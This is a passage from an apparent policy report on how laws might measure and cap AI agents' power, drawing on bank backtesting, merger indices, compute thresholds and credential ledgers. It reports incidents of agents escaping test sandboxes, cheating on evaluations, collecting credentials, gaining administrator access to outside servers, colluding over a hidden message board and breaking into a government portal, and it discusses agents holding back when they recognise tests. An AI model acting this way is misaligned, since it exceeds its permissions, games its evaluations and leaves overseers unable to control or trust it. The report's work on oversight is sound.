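Supervisors also have to decide what counts as the outcome. A bank's daily profit includes fees, which the forecast leaves out, so a good day for fees could hide a trading loss that should have counted as an exception. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which contains the newer rules, requires banks to also calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. Supervisors use whichever calculation gives more exceptions. If a figure is missing for any day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

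### Why the Basel Committee changed the measure

Value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a rare market crash, earning £10,000 on most days and losing £50 million on 0.5% of days. Its value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero, because it loses nothing on more than 99% of days. Backtesting would seldom catch the problem, since the bank would stay in the green zone in about 99% of years.

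Under the Basel rules, *expected shortfall* is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. This bank loses £50 million on one-fifth of those days and almost nothing on the rest, so its expected shortfall is about £10 million. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) traces the reform to the 2008 financial crisis, which showed that banks had too little capital for such losses. The Basel Committee adopted the new rules in 2016 and finished revising them in 2019.

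The rules still use value-at-risk for backtesting. One day's result shows whether a loss exceeded the forecast, but it takes many bad days to show whether a forecast of the average loss on such days was right.

Expected shortfall doesn't stop a bank from choosing a convenient model. In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase was over its value-at-risk limit when the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the unit's figure. The unit's trades went on to lose more than $6 billion. The bank's own review later found that a spreadsheet behind the new model had divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the risk. The error was apparently accidental, but the bank had little reason to look hard for errors that lowered its risk figure.

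The Committee therefore also limited how much a bank can gain from its own model. According to FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, the revision lets supervisors withdraw individual trading desks' permission to use the bank's own models, and limits how much hedging and diversification can reduce required capital. A desk has to use the *standardised approach*, a formula whose inputs the regulator sets, if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or if its risk model's results differ too much from those of the pricing systems that produce its reported profits. The wider Basel rules set a floor on a bank's capital requirement at 72.5% of what it would be under the standardised approaches, though Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the current US proposal doesn't apply this floor to market risk measured with banks' own models.

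More than ten years of work have not produced a common rule. The European Union postponed the new calculation twice, to 1 January 2027. In June 2026, the European Commission adopted changes that would make the comparison with pricing systems a monitoring exercise for three years, because desks were failing it for reasons that might be unrelated to the quality of their models. A bank whose requirement would rise could also apply a temporary multiplier to offset the increase. The EU's banking authority (EBA, 2026) noted in August that the European Parliament and the Council were still examining the changes. Britain plans to introduce the standardised approach in 2027 and the rules for banks' own models in 2028.

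American regulators proposed new bank capital rules in March 2026. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the standardised approach would be the default and that banks would need permission, desk by desk, to use their own models. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026) reports that expected shortfall would replace value-at-risk. The proposal was not yet final at the start of December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that regulators planned to finish by the end of the year, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

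The choice between a bank's own model and the regulator's formula can greatly change how much capital the bank must hold. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), from the trade association for derivatives, estimates that capital for trading would rise by about 89% if banks used the regulator's standardised approach for everything, and by about 30% if they combined it with the models that supervisors have already approved. ISDA represents the banks that would have to hold the extra capital, but even a much smaller gap would give them a strong reason to push to keep using their own models.

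### Market shares

The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. An analyst squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred companies with 1% each score 100.

Suppose six companies sell invoicing software, with shares of 25%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10%. The index is 625 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 1,850. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share of 20% contributes 400 instead of 200, and the index rises to 2,050.

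Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, US competition agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market. The FTC is one of the two agencies that review mergers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in February 2025 that the guidelines would stay in effect. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still describes them in its guide to US practice.

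The merger in the example would trigger the presumption today and would have in 2009, but not in 2011, because the 2010 guidelines had raised the limits to an index of 2,500 and an increase of 200. Carl Shapiro, an economist who helped write the 2010 guidelines, told ION Analytics that lowering the limits without bringing more cases would only widen the gap between the guidelines and actual enforcement.

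The arithmetic is easy to check, and the shares come from the companies' sales records. The hard part is deciding which companies belong in the market. Suppose the merging companies argue that their customers could easily switch to general accounting packages, which would double the size of the market. If ten companies with 5% each supply the added half, the same merger looks harmless.

| Definition of the market | HHI before | Increase | HHI after | Presumed harmful |
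|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing software only | 1,850 | 200 | 2,050 | Yes |
| All accounting software | 713 | 50 | 763 | No |

Economists usually test a proposed market by asking whether a single company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the market is too narrow. The test requires predicting what customers would do in a situation that hasn't happened, much like the predictions an auditor would need for an AI agent's environment model. But economists can often find evidence from similar situations.

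When the office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot tried to merge in 1997, they argued that together they sold only 5.5% of all office products. A federal court accepted the FTC's narrower market of office superstores, in which the merged company would have been the only seller in 15 cities. The evidence included Staples's prices, which were 13% higher in cities with no rival superstore than in cities with two rivals. An auditor who splits one of the invoice agent's outcomes into ten has no comparable evidence to justify the split.

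Companies can also reduce the index by selling part of the business, even if the sale does little for competition. In 2015, the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway won approval for their merger by agreeing to sell stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of the stores they sold and filed for bankruptcy within the year. The projected market shares had depended on Haggen surviving. In a 2025 statement quoted in the Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights*, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the agency should nearly always insist on "clean divestitures of standalone business lines".

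The presumption works because the index is only a starting point that companies can rebut. Once the agency shows that a merger exceeds the limits, they can argue that new competitors will enter the market or that the market shares are misleading. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) found that courts have cited the guidelines mostly for established principles such as this presumption. Checking the result afterwards is harder because economists can study prices after a merger that went ahead, but can't observe whether prices would have risen after one that a court blocked.

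### Computation used in training

AI laws use a number closer to a quantity of raw material, the count of arithmetic steps used to train a model. These steps, mostly multiplications and additions, are called *floating-point operations*. A developer can estimate the total from its hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

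The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that could create *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The developer has to notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and can change the threshold. The developer's duties have applied since August 2025.

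California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The figure is part of a definition, so a developer above it is still covered even if it shows that its model is weak. The total includes later fine-tuning, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing the training into stages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

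Legislators would presumably have preferred to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but researchers had no agreed way to measure them. In SecurityWeek's 2024 article *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre called the operation count roughly the best measure available. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored an earlier California bill with the same threshold, defended the threshold as a clear way to exempt models known to be too weak to cause critical harm. Developers can also calculate the operation count before training, when they cannot yet test the model's abilities.

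In the same article, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such thresholds as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said that the threshold was becoming obsolete because developers were already doing more with less computation. That objection has become harder to answer. A small model can learn from a larger one's answers, and a finished model can often solve harder problems if it gets more time. Neither improvement requires a training run above the threshold.

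Wiener treated the threshold as temporary, and the European Commission's power to change it also helps. But changing the number can't fix a second mismatch, which matters more for power. The training total describes the model, so it doesn't reflect the job the model does. It stays the same even if the IT manager gives the invoice agent the administrator password.

### Counting dollars instead

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at the US market price of cloud computing as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bill applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to shut the system down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and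 $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The bill has not become law, but PolicyRisk lists a co-sponsor who joined on 19 October.

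If an official sets the price, a company can't use a discount from its cloud supplier to stay under the limit. But a fixed dollar limit allows more computing as prices fall. At $2 an hour for one of the chips in the earlier example, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and at $1 it buys twice as many. The threshold in operations would then rise just as developers were learning to do more with each one, presumably the opposite of what the sponsors want. The bill also doesn't say whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price, so a system might drop out of coverage as computing gets cheaper. The Secretary could correct this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year.

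The revenue condition is easy to audit because companies already keep accounts. But it exempts a company that uses its most capable system only internally, even if that system has access to far more than any product on sale does.

The bill uses these numbers only to decide who has to comply. Its emergency powers depend on events, such as a system changing its safety restrictions without authorisation or interfering with an order to shut down. An investigator can establish that such an event happened without calculating how much power the system had.

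### Techniques that could work for power

The rebuttable presumption would be the easiest of these laws' techniques to adapt. A power score that often misjudged individual agents might still be good enough to decide which companies have to explain themselves. But a company needs to know what it would have to prove to rebut the presumption. Merging companies can try to show that prices won't rise. The owner of an invoice agent with a POWER of 4/5 could hardly show that the agent's true score was lower, because the score follows from the chosen reward distribution. The owner could show that the agent's account can't change the approval settings, but then the argument would be about permissions and the score would add little.

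If the law prescribed a formula, auditors who agreed on the inputs would get the same result, as they do with the HHI. Bank regulators could base the inputs of the standardised approach on decades of market prices, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could look up what cloud companies charge. A legislature could also prescribe the discount rate in POWER, but it has no comparable record from which to choose a reward distribution.

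Backtesting is the most valuable of these techniques, but it is the hardest to transfer because it needs an observed outcome, and power that an agent doesn't use produces none. A bank observes its actual profit or loss each day, but the invoice agent's log doesn't show what the agent could do with a password it has never used.

Records can still prove that an estimate was too low. If a company models its agent as able to reach only A and B, and the agent then removes the clerk's approval, the model is wrong. One exception is enough, whereas a bank's model is allowed a few. But no number of days without an exception can prove that the estimate was right or that it was too high.

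An auditor could try to create the missing outcome by telling a test copy of the agent to reach C. If the copy succeeded, that would show that the agent has the power to reach C. Failure would be weaker evidence that it lacks this power, because the copy might recognise the test and hold back. Banks don't have this problem, since market movements don't depend on whether a supervisor is checking.

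The Basel rule on missing data would not require such a test. If an agent's log for a day were incomplete, the law could count that day against the company, so deleting records would never improve the company's result.

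## Money, compute and credentials as observable proxies

Banking and merger rules work best with quantities that somebody already records for another purpose, such as trading profits and sales. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are the money it can spend, the computing power it can use and the credentials it holds. A *credential* is anything that proves to a computer system that its holder is allowed in, such as a password or a digital key. These resources could serve as proxies for power because they are useful for almost any goal. An auditor could measure them without choosing a reward distribution.

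### Money

Money has an obvious unit. Banks, card networks and payment firms record how much an account holds and what it has paid to whom. Two auditors with the same bank statement should agree on these amounts to the cent.

But a statement doesn't show how much of the balance an agent was free to spend, or whether an agent made a given payment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework that would give them access to this information. It matters because spending authority is a better proxy for power than ownership. An office agent that owns nothing may still be able to spend all the money in its employer's bank account.

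The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, records this authority in signed digital documents called *mandates*. An open mandate sets the user's limits before the agent shops, and a closed mandate authorises one particular payment. The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a total budget, a range for the amount, permitted sellers and conditions for reusing the mandate. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and released a version that lets an agent complete a purchase with no human present.

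A signed budget comes close to being an auditable legal quantity, because the user fixes it in advance and anyone with the mandate and the receipts can check the spending against it. But these records are split among several firms. Under AP2, the merchant gets the checkout mandate, while the card networks, the merchant's payment processor and the firm that holds the user's card details get the payment mandate. A signed receipt then goes back to the agent and the firm with the card details, and possibly to the networks. If a user has cards with several firms, perhaps none of them knows how much the agent can spend in total.

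The budget also applies to each mandate rather than to the agent as a whole. A user can sign several mandates, and AP2's *Flow Examples* leaves the method of choosing between them outside the specification and makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing double-spending. That may be good enough for buying groceries, but a regulator would be relying on the agent to help enforce its own limit.

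Other firms are working on the same problem. Mastercard launched a payment system for agents in January 2026 and has contributed a method of recording what users intended, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) describes a joint project that resembles the identity checks banks run on new customers. Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that about two dozen firms have joined another effort to standardise authorisation. A statute written now could require a record of the agent's spending authority, but it couldn't assume everyone would use the same format.

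### Computing power

Compute is usually measured in processor-hours, and one processor-hour is one chip running for one hour. A law would have to specify the chip, because a new one can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. Cloud providers record which customer rented which chips and for how long. These records are fairly reliable because the provider bills for the time and the customer checks the bill.

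Computing power lets an agent think for longer or run more copies of itself. If each copy needs one processor, 40 processor-hours can run one copy for 40 hours or 40 copies for an hour. The training-compute thresholds in AI laws don't measure the computing power available to a running agent, because they apply to the computation used to train the model.

A bill for rented chips doesn't show what they were used for. Matching invoices for 40 hours costs the same as guessing passwords for 40 hours. The bill also lists the customer, not the agent, so if ten agents share one customer account, the provider can't divide the total among them unless the customer has labelled each agent's work. A company that owns its chips gets no bill. An agent may also rent no chips but send thousands of questions to a model running on someone else's chips, in which case the record is a count of the text processed.

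### Credentials

An auditor could count passwords, accounts or individual permissions. A reasonable starting point is the number of accounts with *write access*, which is permission to change data as well as read it. Companies' identity and access systems, the software that controls who can use what, list each account's permissions and usually log each use.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) explains that identity and access systems are designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, can update themselves and may act for many users at once. A monthly list of accounts would miss an agent that existed for ten minutes. The coalition, an industry group, proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to claims that other systems can verify.

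Standards bodies are at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the industry for advice on questions that an auditor would also have. One was how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Another was how to make agents log their actions and intentions in a way that nobody can alter. Their first project would cover agents inside a company and leave out those that arrive from untrusted sources. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "super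 intelligence", which has replaced "AI" in most of the page's text.)

### A ledger for the invoice agent

Suppose the company lets the invoice agent spend $500 a month without the clerk's approval and use 40 processor-hours. The agent can write to two accounts, its limited account in the accounting software and its email. The company has $2 million in the bank.

| Record | Limited account | With the password | After outcome C |
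|---|---|---|---|
| Money it can spend without approval | $500 | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Processor-hours a month | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Accounts with write access | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Taking the password adds 1 to the last row and changes nothing else. The agent would breach a cap on money only after C, when it has removed the clerk's approval and could already empty the bank account. It would never breach a cap of five accounts.

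Suppose instead that the company withholds the password but raises the agent's spending limit to $50,000 and gives it logins for 20 suppliers' websites, where it can only upload a form. Its spending limit has increased a hundredfold and its accounts have gone from 2 to 22, but it still can't remove the clerk's approval or lock out the finance staff. The password alone would give it more power than the extra money and logins combined, so a count of credentials is misleading unless it accounts for their scope, meaning what each one allows its holder to change.

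To record scope, an auditor could note the largest sum an account can pay, how many other accounts it can alter and whether it can grant permissions. If it can grant permissions, the other entries are unreliable, because an administrator account that can't make payments may be able to give itself that right. The auditor therefore has to trace which further permissions each one makes obtainable. In 1976, the computer scientists Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no general method can decide, for every possible access system, whether a user could ever obtain a particular permission. An ordinary company's software is much simpler than the worst case, and an auditor can often trace the permissions by hand. But the trace is reliable only if the software works as designed, and two incidents in 2026 show how much depends on that condition.

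### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to agents trying to cheat on the tests by finding solutions online. On 10 July, an agent shared 14 credentials it had found exposed on the internet, which gave write access to Hugging Face accounts. By 12 July, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a week later they had the same access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

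The credentials row of a ledger would have shown this clearly, rising by 14 on 10 July. The count would then have understated the danger, since administrator-level access to a company's servers gives far more power than a few more user accounts. Going by the two companies' accounts, the money row would have shown nothing.

Computing power is a less clear case. The agents pooled work from separate test runs, so a group could use far more computing power than the total recorded for any one run. But OpenAI also found that the agents most responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort, which should appear in records of computing use.

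Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline of an intrusion and work out which credentials the intruders had touched. When it published this account on 16 July, the company still didn't know which AI model was responsible. An access log identifies the credential, but the user may not be the person it was issued to.

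OpenAI could have made that connection, but it began investigating only on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual identity-related activity. One of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and heavy agent activity had brought down an internal service on 4 July. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. A legal duty to report gains in access would therefore depend on somebody inside the company putting the records together.

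Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists at least ten deaths, economic damage of at least $100 million and loss of control among the events that could trigger the emergency powers in the AI Kill Switch Act. Fourteen credentials that an agent had collected but not yet used would probably matter under the Act only if officials saw collecting them as a loss of control.

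### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face breach, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told the government that the agent had done this "without a private account or password". The agent read some of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had taken credentials or seen personal information.

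This would not have shown up in any of the three proxies. The agent gained no money, computing power or credential, yet it could write to a government server. An auditor who counted the systems an agent can change, instead of the accounts it holds, would have recorded one more system. But the auditor couldn't have taken that count from an access system, because the access system didn't grant the agent's access to the server. The evidence was in the records of what the agent did and in whatever log the server kept.

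Nobody read that evidence for weeks. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of Manifold Security advises companies to assume that they can't see such behaviour either, unless they monitor their agents at runtime.

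The harm seems to have been small, and it is arguably acceptable for a proxy to miss small cases, just as a blood-alcohol limit misses some bad drivers. But the proxies may fail most often for the agents that regulators worry about most, because an agent that can get into systems without a credential is more capable than one that needs a password.

### Ten agents with $999 each

Suppose a law caps the money an AI agent may control at $1,000. Ten agents that control $999 each all comply, although together they control $9,990. Anyone who can start another copy of an agent can get around the cap at almost no cost.

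People have long tried the same thing with banks. American banks must report cash transactions above a threshold, for decades $10,000, so a customer with $18,000 might make two deposits of $9,000. Whatever the customer's purpose, the bank must treat one day's deposits as a single transaction if it knows that they are by or for the same person. Splitting deposits is also a crime, known as *structuring*, if the customer does it to avoid the report, even if the money was earned honestly.

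*Beneficial-ownership* rules apply to the person who controls an account, even if it is in somebody else's name. Anyone with the power to vote or sell more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares generally has to disclose it. People who agree to act together count as one holder, so five allies with 2% each hold 10% and have to disclose it.

These rules add up holdings by finding the person behind them. For AI agents, the law would first have to decide who or what counts as that person. The law article *How to Count AIs* points out that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that even a single agent often consists of several instances running on different models. The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human who is responsible for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals.

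Suppose the ten agents all run on the same model. Six belong to one company and four to another, and three of the first company's agents have begun working on a joint plan with two of the second's.

| What counts as one agent | Largest total |
|---|---|
| Each running copy | $999 |
| All copies that work together | $4,995 |
| All copies with the same owner | $5,994 |
| All copies of the same model | $9,990 |

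With a cap of $5,000, the agents would comply under the definitions in the top two rows and exceed the cap under the others. Adding up by model makes little sense, because the users of a popular model may have nothing to do with each other. Adding up by owner is the easiest to audit, since contracts and bills name the owner, but it turns a limit on agents into a limit on the size of a business. An accounting firm with 1,000 invoice agents for 1,000 separate clients would control $999,000, even if no two of its agents exchanged a message. Adding up by owner would also miss the joint plan, because the plan involves two companies.

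Counting the agents that work together tracks the danger most closely, but it is also the most expensive measure. The Hugging Face breach can be described as the work of one company, of mainly one model, or of "over a thousand" agents (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work alone. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out how the agents had coordinated over the message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers used AI assistants for some of the analysis, which took about $400,000 in credits provided by OpenAI, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They also found that these assistants had much worse judgment than human researchers. A regulator couldn't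 repeat such an investigation for every company each year.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Agents need resources to reach their goals, so *How to Count AIs* predicts that they would share control of a corporation only with agents that have the same goals. Each corporation would then become a single unit with coherent goals.

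This would give an auditor a balance sheet to read. But it works only for resources an agent has to own, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face owned nothing. Human owners could also set up ten algorithmic corporations with $999 each, just as people now hide assets behind chains of ordinary companies, so the law would still need a rule for adding up the corporations' holdings.

### Authority borrowed from a user

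Many consumer agents have no accounts of their own. They shop, book and send email through the user's accounts, so a ledger of the agent's own resources would be empty. The OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, listed this among eight urgent security problems in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) explains that current systems can't distinguish a person's actions from those of the person's agent. The proposed remedy is a separate credential showing that the agent is acting on the user's behalf. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the body that writes many internet standards, would also have the user's details recorded in the audit trail whenever an agent acts for them.

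Even good records don't settle how much power to attribute to an agent. Suppose a user has $30,000 in the bank and gives two agents the login. Each agent can spend $30,000, but together they can still spend only $30,000, so adding their individual limits would count the same money twice. If the user instead signs a $200 mandate for each agent, and the bank enforces it, they can spend $400 in total. An auditor should therefore ask how much a group of agents could spend together, which depends on whether they hold a login or mandates.

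If a provider's agents act for a million people, each with a $200 mandate, those agents can together direct $200 million. None of that money is in the provider's accounts, and each user's bank sees only $200. The counting problem arises again here, since this could be one holding of $200 million or a million holdings of $200. There is a practical reason to add the holdings up in this case, because a fault in the provider's model, or a change to its instructions, could affect every purchase at once.

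### Persuasion

The ledger also does not record influence over people. Every row would stay the same if the clerk started approving whatever the invoice agent recommended.

During the Hugging Face breach, one agent posted a message asking the other agents to hold off while it prepared to copy some data, and OpenAI found that they did. The agent had no formal authority over the others, and a list of permissions would have shown them all as equals.

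*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, builds on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who treated power as a relation between two parties, A and B. A's *bases* are the resources it could use to influence B, its *means* are the ways it uses them, and the *scope* is the set of B's actions that A can affect. The *degree* is how much A changes the probability of each action. Money, computing power and credentials are all bases, and Kim and colleagues describe bases as inert by themselves.

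A company could measure an agent's influence with an experiment. For a month, it could hide the agent's recommendation from the clerk on a random half of the early-payment requests. If the clerk approved 60% of those and 95% of the rest, the agent's advice would have raised the approval rate by 35 percentage points. The experiment needs no list of goals, and an auditor could calculate a margin of error. But a high figure might only mean that the advice is good. The experiment would also miss what Kim and colleagues call preference-shaping power, the ability to change how people think until a decision seems natural. If months of the agent's summaries had convinced the clerk that early payment is always sensible, the clerk would approve the requests with or without a recommendation, and the measured influence would be close to zero.

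### Combining the proxies

A single index of the three proxies would be convenient for a law that sets one threshold. Kim and colleagues point to several indices that have shaped policy. The HHI, used in merger control, combines only market shares, but the Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income, which requires comparing different kinds of thing. V-Dem, which rates how democratic countries are, relies on expert judgments.

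The paper's own proposal, the AI Power Disparity Index, would track power among technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. It isn't designed for individual AI agents. The paper sets out the concept and leaves the numbers to later work.

Any index that combines different resources needs weights. For example, an auditor could divide an agent's money by $10,000, its processor-hours by 1,000 and its number of accounts with write access by 10, then average the results.

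| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $8,000 (0.80) | $500 (0.05) |
| Processor-hours | 200 (0.20) | 100 (0.10) |
| Accounts with write access | 2 (0.20) | 7 (0.70) |
| Index with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Index with half the weight on accounts | 0.35 | 0.39 |

P has more power than Q if the three proxies are weighted equally, but Q has more if accounts get half the weight and the other two proxies get a quarter each. The records are the same in both cases and provide no basis for preferring either set of weights.

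Converting everything into money would avoid the choice if everything had a price. Cloud providers publish prices for processor-hours, but an administrator password has no lawful market price. An auditor could value the password at the most its holder could pay out, which is $2 million for the invoice agent, but that figure would omit the power to lock the finance staff out of the system.

Multiplying the proxies to get an index of power would be a mistake. If Q spent its last $500, its index would fall to zero even though it still had write access to seven accounts. Since 2010, the Human Development Index has multiplied its components instead of averaging them, which makes it harder for a high score on one to offset a low score on another. That makes sense for human development, because a rich country where people die young is not doing well.

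Kim and colleagues would ask a panel of experts which indicators to use and how to tell whether they are comparable. The panel would follow the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again until their views settle. This is a reasonable way to build an index for informing public debate, as they intend. They say the index does not aim at an ideal or equal balance of power. A company facing a fine would have more reason to object to this method, because another panel might have put the company under the limit.

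They also acknowledge that the dimensions of power may not be commensurable, and their framework allows one dimension to be compared at a time. For the proxies, this would mean reporting that P has more money and computing power and Q has more accounts, without saying which is more powerful. An agent that exceeded another on every proxy would rank higher under any positive weights.

Even that ranking depends on how the company arranges its accounts. Suppose the index gives the number of accounts half the weight, and Q's owner merges Q's seven accounts into one that keeps all their permissions. Q's index would drop from 0.39 to 0.09, although Q could still change everything it could before.

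## Ways to write and audit a rule

Merging accounts would help Q's owner only if the law treated the index as the test of guilt. A legislature could give a number a smaller job than that. It has at least four options:

1. *Prescribed test.* An agent breaks the rule if it scores above a cap in a test environment that the regulator specifies, with goals that the regulator lists.
2. *Weighted cap.* The rule limits recorded resources, and the regulator uses a formal measure only to decide how much each resource counts.
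3. *Trigger.* A high score starts an investigation but does not prove a breach.
4. *Open standard.* The law forbids an agent to gain "undue" power, and measures of power reach the court only as expert evidence.

| Design | What the auditor needs | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed test | The test environment and a working copy of the agent | On either side, as the law chooses |
| Weighted cap | Lists of permissions, spending limits and computing bills | On the regulator, who must show what the agent held |
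| Trigger | Logs at first, then access records, staff and perhaps the model | None for the investigation, but the regulator must prove any breach |
| Open standard | Anything relevant, including logs and authorisations | On the regulator or prosecutor |

### How proxies drift

All of these designs except the open standard depend on a proxy, and lawmakers have often chosen proxies that stopped working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, calls a rule *misspecified* when the term or number it relies on fails to serve the rule's purpose. The paper borrows two kinds of failure from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule can be *overinclusive*, covering conduct outside its purpose, or *underinclusive*, missing conduct it should cover.

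In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a circuit. An object isn't in orbit until it has circled the earth once, so the missile was legal. The Soviet Union agreed to a better-worded ban in 1979.

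Numerical limits also drift from their purpose. In 1991, the US restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by 2000. By then, anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, limits of this kind stayed in force until 2006. A cap on each agent's resources would have the same weakness if a company could split the resources among copies of the agent.

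The paper recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule regularly and update it quickly. Updates may still come too slowly for AI agents. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips that complied, and the Commerce Department took a year to announce a ban on them. A company can rearrange an agent's permissions in an afternoon. A purpose clause would work sooner, because a court could use it to count seven accounts as seven even after a company merged them. But American courts usually resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

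A rule can also limit updates to one direction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, would let an official raise but not lower its training-compute threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt weak models as computing gets cheaper, but it would not cover models that become dangerous with less computation.

### A prescribed test

Suppose a regulator builds a simulated accounting system and tells a copy of the invoice agent to bring about A, B, C and D in turn, many times each. The regulator converts the success rates into bits with the formula Heitzig and Potham devised for people, log₂ Σp², where p is the success rate for one goal. The rule caps the score at 1.0 bit. From the limited account, the agent always achieves A and B and never C or D, so it scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and complies. If it has the password and always achieves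 all four, it scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and breaks the rule.

The auditor doesn't need logs or a theory of the agent's goals, but the copy must have the same model, instructions and tools as the agent the company uses in practice. A company could technically comply by testing the agent with a limited account and then giving it the password, so the law would have to require a new test after every such change.

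The company could also train its agent to fail at C and D whenever it recognises the simulated office. To make this harder, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends running tests in environments where the company can't observe or influence them.

### Error at the cap

An agent that has the password but succeeds at each of the four goals only 71% of the time also scores about 1.0 bit, because 4 × 0.71² is about 2. The auditor has to estimate those success rates from a limited number of runs. With 86 runs per goal, the score's *standard error* (how much it varies by chance from one test to the next) is about 0.1 bits.

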